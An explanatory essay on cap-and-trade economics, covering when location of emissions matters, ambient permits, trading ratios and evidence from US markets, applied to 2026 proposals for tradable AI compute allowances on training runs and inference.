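# Why AI compute differs from pollution as a tradable capped commodity

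## How does emissions trading work, and what would a cap on compute limit?

In emissions trading, or cap and trade, a government limits the total amount of a pollutant that a group of firms may release and lets the firms buy and sell the right to release it. Some writers want to treat the computing power behind artificial intelligence the same way, although no government does so yet. That approach is doubtful, mainly because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the danger from computing power may depend on who holds it and how much of it goes into a single AI system.

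### The mechanism

The case for regulating pollution starts from external costs, which fall on people who had no part in the decisions behind them. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for coal and labour but not for lung disease downwind, so electricity sells too cheaply and the station burns more coal than it would if the owner paid for the damage. Krier and Montgomery, in *Resource Allocation, Information Cost and the Form of Government Intervention*, describe such cases as ones where "markets fail to mediate interactions between individuals".

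A government can tax each ton of emissions, as the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. It then sets the price, and firms' responses determine the quantity. Or it can set the quantity and let the market determine the price, an idea that *Emissions Trading* (Mehling and Gardiner, 2026) credits to the economist John Dales in 1968. That quantity is the aggregate cap. The regulator issues allowances up to the cap, each a legal permission to emit one unit, and at the end of the period every firm must hand in one allowance for each unit it emitted.

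*Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) gives the history of the usual example, the American acid rain programme. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. It covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, when a national cap took effect at half the 1980 level. Each allowance covered one ton of emissions. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and owners paid $2,000 for every ton they emitted beyond their allowances. Owners could sell spare allowances or bank them for a later year.

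The regulator can auction the first allowances or give them away. An auction raises public money and, according to ICAP (the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum of governments that run or plan emissions trading systems), reveals a price. If the allowances are free, the regulator can divide them by "grandfathering", which bases each firm's share on its past emissions, or by "benchmarking", which multiplies a firm's output by a standard emission rate. Under benchmarking, a firm that emits less than the standard rate gets more allowances than it needs. The sulphur programme gave most of its allowances away on the basis of fuel use in 1985–87 and held back about 2.8% a year for auction. Regulators give allowances away mostly for political reasons. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003) observes that existing users, unlike future users, can often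 block a new scheme.

### Two power stations under one cap

Suppose two power stations, A and B, each emit 100 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 100. A is modern, and each further ton it cuts costs $2 more than the one before, so its fiftieth ton costs about $100. B is old, and each further ton it cuts costs $6 more than the one before, so its fiftieth costs about $300. The total cost of cutting q tons is q² dollars for A and 3q² dollars for B.

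If the law orders each station to cut 50 tons, A spends $2,500 and B spends $7,500. Suppose the government instead gives each station 50 allowances and lets them trade. B would pay up to $300 to avoid cutting its fiftieth ton, and A could cut a fifty-first for a little over $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so B buys an allowance and A cuts the extra ton. The next trade saves slightly less, because A's next ton costs more to cut and the last ton B still has to cut costs less. Trading stops when A cuts 75 tons and B cuts 25, because one more ton would then cost either of them about $150.

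| | A cuts | B cuts | A's cost of cutting | B's cost of cutting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 50 tons | 50 tons | $2,500 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| With trade | 75 tons | 25 tons | $5,625 | $1,875 | $7,500 |

Emissions total 100 tons in both rows, but the cuts in the second cost a quarter less. If A sells B all 25 allowances at $150 each, B pays A $3,750, and both owners are better off than under equal cuts, A by $625 and B by $1,875.

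Economists call the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions the marginal abatement cost, and the efficiency argument for trading rests on making this cost equal across firms. If one firm can cut a ton more cheaply than another, having it make the cut instead lowers the total cost without changing total emissions. The regulator does not need to know any firm's costs, because each manager compares the cost of cutting the next ton with the market price of a permit, then cuts if cutting is cheaper and buys a permit if it is not.

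How the government hands out the allowances does not affect how much each station cuts. If it had auctioned all 100 at $150, A would still have cut 75 tons and B 25, because an owner who uses an allowance either pays $150 for it or gives up the $150 from selling it. The auction would only move $15,000 from the two owners to the treasury. The economist David Montgomery proved the general result in 1972, and Tietenberg concludes that a regulator can use the first allocation to win political support or pursue fairness without raising the total cost. The proof requires a competitive market, in which no firm can move the price by itself, and trading costs too low to deter trades. Two stations alone would haggle over the price, so A and B represent many stations of each kind.

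Trade also leaves B emitting 75 tons and A only 25. The calculation assigns no loss to this uneven split, which is correct only if the damage depends on total emissions and not on who emits them.

The sulphur programme worked roughly as the theory predicts. Emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the programme saved between 15% and 90% of what conventional rules would have cost. The range is wide because the saving depends on which rules Congress would have passed instead. More than half of the saving came from banking, which let firms choose when to cut emissions.

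### What compute is

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment, uses the word for specialised chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, and notes that it can also mean calculations per second or the hardware alone. Someone designing a cap has to choose whether to count the operations a firm performs or the chips it has available and for how long.

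Operations are counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Modern AI models are neural networks, very long chains of these operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and Nvidia sells several generations, so analysts express a mixed stock as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but real jobs run well below that. At 40% of peak, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

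Developers spend compute on three activities:

- Training produces or improves a model. The computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, over and over. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the most compute-intensive part of development. It includes later rounds that refine a model after its initial training.
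- Experiments are the trial runs, mostly smaller, in which researchers find out which designs and data are worth a large run.
- Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

A single answer takes very little compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a question and reply totaling 750 tokens (word fragments) from a model with half a trillion weights, or roughly two operations per weight per token. One H100 chip would need a second or two. But OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handles some 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at this rate would take around 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Bornstein and Bedi consider the estimate conservative because newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

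Those models also make it harder to distinguish making a system more capable from using it. Earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. A cap that counted only training would miss part of what makes current systems capable.

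The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the assessment that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the leading runs were approaching 10²⁷. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 300,000 H100s a little over three months.

Single sites of that size exist. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves the developer Anthropic, had about 500,000, and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million across all the data centres it rented. Chipmakers had by then sold roughly 20 million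 H100-equivalents worldwide, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI calls its figures for individual developers more tentative than its usual work. They also go out of date quickly, since the world stock tripled in 2025 and OpenAI's share of it grew faster still.

A cap on total compute would limit the size of any one run only if it were extremely tight or if no firm could gather a large share of the allowances. Sixteen million H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, on the same 40% assumption, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about half a percent of the world's annual supply. If a government halved that supply, there would still be enough for a hundred such runs, provided the chips were used for nothing else.

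Counting compute should be the easier part of capping it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is better suited to regulation than data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, they say, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

### By-product and input

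Emissions are an unwanted by-product. A power company sells electricity, and it would get rid of its sulphur emissions if that were free. Its customers wouldn't notice. *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists ways to comply that include scrubbers that clean the exhaust before it leaves the chimney, better plant efficiency and a switch to cleaner fuel. The company can do any of these and still supply electricity.

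Compute is an input that developers buy because more of it makes a better product. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, a model's error, or "loss", falls as 1/xᵏ, where x is the number of FLOP and k is a positive constant. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2⁻ᵏ. The gains shrink as x grows but never reach zero, so a developer with free compute would always want more, whereas a power company with free scrubbers would want to emit no sulphur.

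Abatement, the word for cutting emissions, therefore means something different for compute. A firm can compute less, by building a smaller model, running fewer experiments or giving customers fewer or shorter answers, or it can get the same result from fewer operations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which US export rules cut off from the best chips, built models that use only part of the network for each token, and Bornstein and Bedi credit it with matching leading models at a fraction of the cost. Whether an efficiency gain saves allowances also depends on the unit of the cap. A chip that uses less electricity per operation saves allowances denominated in power but not those denominated in FLOP.

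A scrubber removes sulphur from smoke, so each allowance it frees corresponds to a ton of pollution kept out of the air. Efficiency gains in AI training, such as DeepSeek's, do not necessarily reduce harm in the same way. If a developer finds a training method that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP, it can sell the spare allowances or use them to train a more capable model. The new method reduces the harm from electricity use for a given capability, but does not reduce any harm that comes from what the model can do.

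The usefulness of compute does not by itself rule out a market in it. Governments already ration valuable things with tradable permits, and Tietenberg cites a 1999 survey that found 75 such schemes in fisheries and nine in air pollution. In a sulphur market, the allowances go to the firms whose emissions are most expensive to cut, whereas in a compute market they would go to the firms that expect to earn the most from more computation.

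## When does it not matter who pollutes?

The trade between stations A and B is harmless if the pollutant is uniformly mixed, meaning a ton does the same damage whoever emits it. Carbon dioxide is the usual example. It spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a ton from Texas warms the planet as much as a ton from Poland. Soot is non-uniformly mixed because it lands mostly near the chimney, so the damage depends on how many people live there.

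### The condition

Let e₁ stand for the emissions of source 1, e₂ for those of source 2, and so on. For a uniformly mixed pollutant, total damage is

D(e₁ + e₂ + …)

When source 1 sells source 2 an allowance, e₁ falls by one ton and e₂ rises by one. Total emissions stay the same, and so does the damage. Only the cost of cutting emissions changes. This is true whatever the shape of the damage function D. The thousandth ton may do a hundred times as much harm as the first, but trade still adds no harm if that ton does the same harm whichever source emits it.

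For a non-uniformly mixed pollutant, each place j needs a damage formula of its own:

Dⱼ(a₁ⱼe₁ + a₂ⱼe₂ + …)

Economists call the share of source i's emissions that reaches place j a transfer coefficient, written aᵢⱼ. If source 1 sells t allowances to source 2, the pollution reaching place j changes by t × (a₂ⱼ − a₁ⱼ), so the air gets worse wherever source 2 has the larger coefficient. One-for-one trade is guaranteed not to worsen the air anywhere only if all the sources have the same coefficient at each place. Besides distance, the coefficients depend on the height and diameter of the stack, the temperature and speed of the gas, and the weather (Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg, *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, 1983), so two neighbouring chimneys can have quite different effects.

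A cap on compute would meet the first condition only if the harm from AI depended on the total number of operations, regardless of who performed them or how they were grouped into training runs.

Suppose plant U is upwind of a city and does 3 units of damage per ton it emits, while plant R, in open country, does 1. Each emits 50 tons, so the total damage is 150 + 50 = 200. R then sells U ten allowances.

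| | U emits | R emits | Total emissions | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 50 tons | 50 tons | 100 tons | 200 |
| One-for-one trade | 60 tons | 40 tons | 100 tons | 220 |
| Trade at 3:1 | 60 tons | 20 tons | 80 tons | 200 |

The one-for-one trade complies with the cap but raises the damage by a tenth. Under a trading ratio of 3:1, R must give up three tons for every extra ton U emits, which brings the damage back to 200. Conversely, if U cuts 10 tons, R may emit 30 more, which raises total emissions to 120 tons but leaves the damage at 200. If both plants did 2 units of damage per ton, any one-for-one trade would leave the damage at 200.

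One-for-one trade can also reduce the damage. If U had sold the ten allowances to R, the damage would have fallen to 180. But the market price does not reflect the difference in damage between the plants. Allowances go to the plant where cutting pollution is more expensive, and which plant that is depends on engineering.

A single trading ratio works here because the example has one damage figure for each plant. Suppose instead that a ton from U adds 3 units of pollution to the air of a city and 1 to that of a village, while a ton from R adds 1 unit in the city and 2 in the village. If U emits another ton, R must cut three tons to keep the city's pollution unchanged but only half a ton to do the same for the village, so no single ratio keeps pollution unchanged in both places.

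### A permit for each place

Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972) starts from Kenneth Arrow's finding that markets could in principle handle external harms if each harm were a separate commodity, identified by its type, who causes it and who suffers it. But each of those markets would have one buyer and one seller, so nothing would push the price to its competitive level.

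The solution in Montgomery's paper, which Krupnick and colleagues restate, does without the sufferers as traders. The government sets a limit qⱼ on the concentration of the pollutant at each place j. The problem is then to find the emissions that minimise the total cost of cutting, subject to

a₁ⱼe₁ + a₂ⱼe₂ + … ≤ qⱼ at every place j.

His first system uses "pollution licences", which later writers call ambient permits. Each gives the right to add one unit of concentration at one named place. For every ton, the owner of plant U would need three city permits and one village permit, and the owner of R would need one city permit and two village permits. If a city permit costs p₁ and a village permit costs p₂, another ton costs U's owner 3p₁ + p₂.

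The theorem is that a competitive market in these permits meets every limit at the lowest total cost, however the regulator first hands the permits out. The regulator has to know the coefficients but, as before, not the firms' costs. The permit price for each place ends up equal to how much total costs would fall if the limit there were one unit looser. The price is zero where the air is cleaner than the limit requires.

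His second system uses "emission licences", which give the right to emit at a certain rate anywhere. Firms may trade them as long as no trade makes the air worse at any place. This system has a much weaker guarantee than the first, because it is sure to reach the lowest cost only if the initial allocation puts every place exactly at its limit. When there are more places than plants, such an allocation usually doesn't exist. If the village starts well below its limit, the rule permanently preserves that unused margin. When the cheapest way to meet both limits would use some of the margin, trading stops too early, leaving the air cleaner than the government required and costs higher than necessary.

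Krupnick and colleagues therefore proposed "pollution offsets". Firms trade the right to emit, and a trade may make the air worse in some places as long as it breaks no limit anywhere. The regulator keeps a record of every source and runs each trade through a model of the local air before approving it. Krupnick and colleagues show that, whatever the starting point, profitable trades remain until firms reach the lowest-cost allocation.

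They do not show that any set of prices would lead traders to that result. Tietenberg's *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (1995) cites later work, some of it his own, which found that ordinary permit markets are unlikely to sustain it. When firms trade two at a time, an early trade may use up the margin below the pollution limit at one location and rule out a better trade later.

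Offsets also protect less than they seem to. A trade that moves pollution from the city to the village passes the test if the village stays under its limit, even though the villagers then breathe dirtier air. This harms them only if the pollutant does damage below the limit.

When a pollutant mixes perfectly, all these systems become the same, because there is one place to protect and every source has the same coefficient, so any ton offsets any other. Krupnick and colleagues give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer wherever they are released.

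### Ambient permits in St. Louis

Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982), in *The Empirical Properties of Two Classes of Designs for Transferable Discharge Permit*, tested both kinds of permit in a model of St. Louis. They modeled the 27 largest fixed sources of particulates (soot and dust), which accounted for about 80% of the region's emissions, and predicted air quality at nine places. They used a diffusion model with stack heights and local winds to estimate how much each source affected each place, and took the price of filters and scrubbers from government documents. They calculated which plants would cut emissions and which would buy permits under six permit designs.

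Ambient permits were the cheapest design, as the theorem implies. Emission permits that traded one-for-one across the region cost substantially more for the same air quality at the dirtiest place. With emission permits, the regulator has to lower the regional total until that place is clean enough, and because every plant faces the same permit price, distant plants must spend as much on the last ton they cut as nearby plants do. Ambient permits let distant plants cut less, and at the looser standards they allowed at least twice as many tons of emissions as emission permits did for the same pollution level at the dirtiest place.

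An ambient system protects only the places included in its model. Atkinson and Tietenberg thought the extra tons of particulates were harmless because their effects are almost entirely local. But they warned that sulphur oxides, which travel much further, could cause serious harm beyond the nine places.

Emission permits also missed the targets, and only the ambient permits met every one tested. The regulator in the model followed a common rule of thumb, that improving the dirtiest place by a given percentage takes the same percentage cut in regional emissions. With a target of 2 micrograms per cubic metre, one-for-one trade produced 4.44 at the worst place, and with a target of 4 it produced 6.62. Trading zones did not reliably fix this. One three-zone design met the target of 2, but the other three-zone design reached 2.61 and a six-zone design reached 2.88.

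Permit prices in the ambient market were erratic. At the strictest standard, only one of the nine places had a permit price above zero, because meeting the limit there brought every other place below its own limit. At another place, the price went from $100 to zero, then to $653 and $2,606, and back to zero as the standard tightened step by step. Prices like these would give little guidance to a plant owner deciding whether to install a scrubber that will last for decades.

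A single market based on pollution at the dirtiest place cost only slightly more than the full set of nine markets. It also overshot the targets, but by less than emission permits did at most of the stricter standards. New plants might locate elsewhere and make another place the dirtiest. These results come from simulations of one pollutant in one city, and they assume that no firm could influence a permit price, which is a generous assumption with only 27 plants.

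### Why regulators avoided ambient permits

By 1995, after almost two decades of emissions trading in the United States, Tietenberg found that working programmes had avoided the ambient system. The most common choice was to allow one-for-one trades but let the regulator forbid particular ones.

One reason is that a plant needs permits from a separate market for each place its smoke reaches, and it may have to buy in one market while it sells in another. Krupnick and colleagues calculate that if m plants take part in offset trading, at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs might trade, and that ambient permits for n places can multiply that number by n. For St. Louis, with 27 plants and nine places, that is up to 351 deals under offsets and 3,159 under ambient permits.

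Each of those markets also has few traders, since only plants that affect a place need permits for it. Dividing a region into smaller zones has a similar drawback. A zone whose plants all have similar effects is likely to contain only a few, so one large plant can influence the price.

Both systems also require a lot of information. An ambient system for St. Louis needs 243 coefficients, one for each pairing of plant and place, and a new filter or scrubber can change a plant's coefficients by altering how the gas leaves the stack. A zonal system requires even more information, because the regulator has to decide how many allowances each zone gets, and the right number depends on every plant's costs. Krupnick and colleagues remark that with all this information "a market would hardly be necessary", since the regulator could tell each plant what to do.

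The extra cost of ignoring where pollution is emitted varies enormously. Tietenberg collected eight modelling studies that compared one-for-one emission permits with the cheapest way to reach the same air quality. For sulphates in Los Angeles, the permits cost 7% more than the minimum. For nitrogen dioxide in Chicago, they cost about 34 times the minimum and more than twice as much as the conventional rules that regulators had proposed. These figures assume that the regulator knows exactly how many permits to issue. A real regulator would issue fewer to be safe, which would raise costs further.

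Three programmes that ignored location had particular grounds for doing so:

- Modelling before the American sulphur programme suggested that free trade would put the largest cuts where a more complicated system would also have put them, and local air-quality standards still applied on top of the allowances.
- When the United States phased lead out of petrol, pipelines mixed the fuel of different refiners, which evened out the differences that trading created.
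- Santiago in Chile required such large cuts in particulates that any shift caused by trade was small beside them.

In each case the regulator had some evidence, specific to the pollutant and the place, that it made little difference who held the permits.

Other regulators restricted trade by location. From June 1990, the Los Angeles basin had 38 zones, and firms could sell credits for emission cuts only to buyers downwind. The San Francisco Bay Area required 1.1 tons of cuts for each new ton if the two sources were less than two miles apart, 1.2 tons up to 15 miles and 2 tons beyond that. Tietenberg considers such ratios misguided because they penalise distance itself. The correct ratio depends on how each source affects the air that people breathe, and a distant source may do less damage than a near one.

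Even well-founded ratios go out of date, because the right ratio changes as plants open, close and move. Regulators can avoid fixed ratios by approving each trade individually, but that can be expensive. The federal rules often required air modelling for trades between distant sources, and the expense could cancel the gain from trading, so many trades were within one plant or between neighbours.

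Tietenberg cites a study of American power companies which found that even trade between chimneys of the same plant would save 30–60% of the cost of new sulphur rules, compared with no trade. Widening trade to the whole state, and then to other states, added progressively smaller savings. So a regulator who restricts trade to prevent local harm may still keep most of the savings.

### Hot spots in working markets

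A hot spot is a place where damage rises because allowances have moved there, even though total emissions are unchanged. Researchers using models in the 1980s predicted hot spots, but the evidence from working markets is less clear, partly because researchers have to estimate what each plant would have emitted without the market.

Los Angeles has had a larger trading scheme, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), since 1994. It limits trade in permits for nitrogen oxides between the coast and inland areas. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, summarise two studies that reached different conclusions about who benefited. The economist Meredith Fowlie found no evidence that the scheme conflicted with equity. Grainger and Ruangmas (2018) modelled where the wind carried the pollution and found larger improvements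 in richer areas. They also found that Black communities gained relative to white ones, and Hispanic communities lost.

Counting only the people who live near a plant is a poor way to measure exposure to nitrogen oxides, which travel and react in the air. Grainger and Ruangmas used a wind model, so their finding is better evidence about exposure. It does not prove that there was a hot spot, because one group can gain less than another while the air improves for both.

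Deschenes and Weber report a milder result from Shapiro and Walker (2021), who studied twelve American markets in which new polluters buy offsets from existing ones and found no meaningful change in the gap in pollution exposure between demographic groups. But averages over large groups can hide a street or town where the air got worse, so the study is weaker evidence about hot spots than about inequality.

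Carbon dioxide mixes uniformly in the atmosphere, so its effect on the climate does not depend on where it is released. But the chimneys covered by California's carbon market also release soot and nitrogen oxides, so a trade that is harmless for the climate can move local pollution. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) tracked this pollution through the air to the people who breathed it, and concluded that the market had not widened the gap in exposure between groups and may have narrowed it. Deschenes and Weber object that the analysis did not estimate how much the market caused each plant to cut its emissions. If plants responded very differently, applying an average response to all of them would put some of the improvement in the wrong places. This objection does not overturn the broad finding, but it makes the finding a poor guide to any particular neighbourhood.

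American disputes over location have also gone to court. Fowlie and Muller (2010), in *Designing markets for pollution when damages vary across sources*, recount that a 2004 proposal to let power stations trade mercury emissions drew a record number of public comments, many from critics who thought trading was unsuitable for a toxic pollutant with local effects. Courts later invalidated the rule. In 2008 a federal court also ruled against a regional programme for nitrogen oxides, largely because it did not stop sources in one state from polluting the air in states downwind.

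### The NOx Budget Program

The most detailed evidence comes from the NOx Budget Program, which capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in 20 eastern states and Washington, D.C., between 2003 and 2008. NOx helps form ozone and fine particles, and a ton does more damage in some places than in others. Regulators therefore considered limiting trade between regions, but decided the benefit would not justify the complexity and let all sources trade one-for-one.

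Deschenes and Weber compared monthly emissions from 3,722 generating units across the continental United States, inside and outside the programme, before and after it began, and in summer and the rest of the year. They found that the programme reduced monthly emissions by 28%. To see which units had cut emissions, they estimated what each would have emitted in summer without the programme, using data from months and places with no cap. Coal units cut an average of 112 tons a month, but individual units ranged from a cut of 1,038 tons to an increase of 165.

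They estimate that the cuts cost $413 million, and that requiring every coal unit to cut emissions by the same percentage would have cost about six times as much. Yet the air-quality benefits were about the same under both policies, in total and for each demographic group, because the damage from a unit's emissions was only weakly related to the cost of cutting them. Trading therefore did not systematically move pollution towards people or away from them.

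The rules of one-for-one trade did not guarantee this good result, which depended on where American coal plants were and what equipment they had. If the plants that did the most damage had also been the most expensive to clean, the same rules would have moved emissions towards them. The estimate is from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the comparison of benefits covers only fine particles.

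### When trading ratios backfire

A regulator who knows how much damage each source does could adjust the exchange rate, as in the 3:1 trade between U and R. In 2010, Fowlie and Muller estimated what this would have done in the NOx Budget Program. They calculated the damage per ton for each source and simulated the owners' choice of equipment with and without these adjusted rates. In the simulation, damage-based trading raised annual costs by about $12 million and lowered annual damage by about $62 million, a net gain of almost $50 million, or 17%.

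Fowlie and Muller reversed this result in a later version, *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources* (2013). They found that damage-based trading would have left society worse off than the one-for-one trading that regulators had chosen. They attribute this to the cost of cutting emissions, which appears to have been higher than expected.

More accurate exchange rates can do harm, as the example of U and R shows. Suppose cutting q tons costs q² dollars at R, as at station A, and the regulator expects it to cost 3q² at U, as at station B. A unit of damage costs society $30, so a ton does $90 of damage at U and $30 at R. The regulator can issue either 70 ordinary allowances, one for each ton, or 140 damage-based allowances, of which U must hand in three for each ton and R one. If costs are as expected, total emissions are 70 tons either way. But suppose cutting at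 U turns out to cost three times as much as expected, or 9q².

| | U cuts | R cuts | Cost of cutting | Value of damage avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as expected, one-for-one | 7.5 tons | 22.5 tons | $675 | $1,350 | $675 |
| Costs as expected, 3:1 | 15 tons | 15 tons | $900 | $1,800 | $900 |
| U's costs triple, one-for-one | 3 tons | 27 tons | $810 | $1,080 | $270 |
| U's costs triple, 3:1 | 10 tons | 30 tons | $1,800 | $1,800 | $0 |

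If the regulator has guessed the costs correctly, the 3:1 ratio is better by $225. If U's costs triple, one-for-one trade is better by $270.

The ratio fixes total damage at 140 units, whatever the cost. With one-for-one trade, U responds to its higher costs by buying more allowances, and damage rises from 155 units to 164. Because cutting at U has become so expensive, the ideal level of damage is now 170 units. The cruder one-for-one system therefore does better, because it lets damage rise toward that level.

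A tax equal to the damage, $90 a ton at U and $30 at R, would do better than either kind of permit. Each owner would cut emissions until cutting another ton cost more than the tax. U would cut 5 tons and R would cut 15, for a net gain of $450. Fowlie and Muller likewise found that prices based on damage would have worked better in the NOx market than permits based on damage.

The result depends on how far and in which direction the regulator's guess is wrong. In the example, the ratio does better if the guess is good, so the result does not show that trading ratios are usually harmful. Holland and Yates (2015) make a more general point in *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets*. If the regulator knows every firm's costs, permits should trade in proportion to the damage each source does. If only the firms know their costs, a different ratio is generally better, because the ratio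 also affects how total emissions respond to surprises.

In a global carbon market, equal damages would imply one-for-one trade. Trading a uniformly mixed pollutant this way leaves damage unchanged, but it may not be the most efficient rule. In two examples, the carbon market and a regional nitrogen market, the gains from using better ratios ranged from substantial to trivial.

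## Who has proposed tradable compute allowances, and what harm would they limit?

Three proposals for tradable compute allowances appeared in 2026. One would cap large training runs, another the electricity that AI companies use to serve customers, and a third chip production. Whether companies could safely trade the allowances one-for-one depends on the harm each cap is meant to limit.

### Permits for high-stakes training runs

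Joel Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who, according to his World Economic Forum profile, studies tradable compute permits. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the Forum published in February 2026, he outlines a scheme with these steps:

1. A regulator decides which training runs count as "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and other signs of capability.
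2. It caps the compute available for all such runs in a given period.
3. It auctions permits denominated in units of compute, and developers may resell them.
4. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings determine a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute.
5. Auditors check developers at random, and penalties escalate.
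6. The auction revenue pays for auditors, evaluation facilities and safety research in countries that lack them.

The multiplier is a trading ratio, like the 3:1 ratio between plants U and R. Let xᵢ stand for the compute that developer i puts into high-stakes runs and mᵢ for its multiplier. The cap Q then requires

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … ≤ Q

Christoph gives no formula or figures, so this example uses invented ones. The regulator issues 200 permits, each covering 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. A careful developer has a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one has 2. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires 50 permits from the careful developer and 200 from the careless one, so the 200 permits cover either four such runs by the careful developer or one by the careless one. The cap therefore does not fix total compute, which could be anywhere from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

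This arrangement assumes that damage depends only on the weighted total, D(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …). As long as every run is above the threshold, it makes no difference how developers divide their compute, so ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP need as many permits as one run of 10²⁷. The weights also imply that good safeguards make up for scale, since the careful developer may use four times as much compute as the careless one for the same presumed harm. Atkinson and Tietenberg could estimate their coefficients for St. Louis from stack heights and winds, but evaluators have no comparable model of how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe. They know even less about whether a single number can capture who the buyer is.

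Timing is also a problem, because evaluators can test a model only once it exists, but a developer wants to know what a run will cost before starting it. If the regulator sets the multiplier in advance, from the developer's record and plans, it will miss any dangerous ability that appears during training. If the regulator waits for the tests, a developer could finish a run and discover that it owes four times as many permits as it bought. Christoph does not say which approach he has in mind.

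He wants regulators to audit runs at random instead of policing every run in real time, with fines large enough to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If the permits for a run cost $100 million and auditors catch one evader in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. Random checks suit a harm that builds up gradually, like pollution, because one missed violation adds only a few tons to a large total. They suit catastrophic harm much less well, because a single missed run might cause the catastrophe and a fine would come too late.

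Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He expects it will be hard to define high-stakes runs and to stop developers from splitting workloads to stay below the threshold. He also warns that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private innovation. As a further caution, he cites the first European carbon permits, which were so plentiful that their price crashed.

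He replies that bank regulators face similar problems when they weight a bank's assets by risk to decide how much capital it must hold, and that imperfect pricing is still better than none. The comparison supports the risk weights but not the trading, because a bank must hold capital against its own risks and cannot buy another bank's unused permission to take them.

### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference for customers and exempt training. They fear that a cap on all FLOP would be unrealistic and would hold back frontier research. Inference also earns AI companies most of their money, so allowances for it would be valuable to a small company with a surplus to sell. They also cite research that attributes an outsized share of AI's emissions to inference. Companies above a set number of FLOP would have to take part. They would get their allowances free, because Bornstein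 and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay.

The allowances are denominated in electric power. Company i receives

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

where Oᵢ is the number of FLOP the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years, and B is a benchmark for electricity per FLOP. Cᵢ is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that has broken the rules or behaved like a monopolist. If the company itself needs Eᵢ units of electricity per FLOP, its allowances cover

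Fᵢ = Aᵢ / Eᵢ

Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of electricity per unit of computation, and two companies each perform 100 units of computation. Each receives 100 allowances, and each allowance covers 1 unit of electricity. The efficient company needs only 0.8 units of electricity per unit of computation, so it can sell 20 allowances and compute as much as before. The inefficient company needs 1.25 units, so it has to buy 25 allowances.

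Bornstein and Bedi then model a company's choice. Without the scheme, it picks the number of FLOP, x, that maximises

u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

The first term is the model's error, which falls as x grows, and a is the cost of electricity, cooling and equipment per FLOP. Setting the derivative to zero gives x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With the scheme, the company can also sell y FLOP's worth of allowances at a price b, or buy them if y is negative. It maximises −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F. Since a spare allowance is worth money, the company never leaves one unused, and y = F − x. Substituting this gives

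−x⁻ᵏ − (a + b)x + bF

The last term does not depend on x, so the company behaves as if each FLOP cost a + b instead of a, which gives x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). This is always smaller than before, which is why Bornstein and Bedi claim that the scheme "provably" reduces computation.

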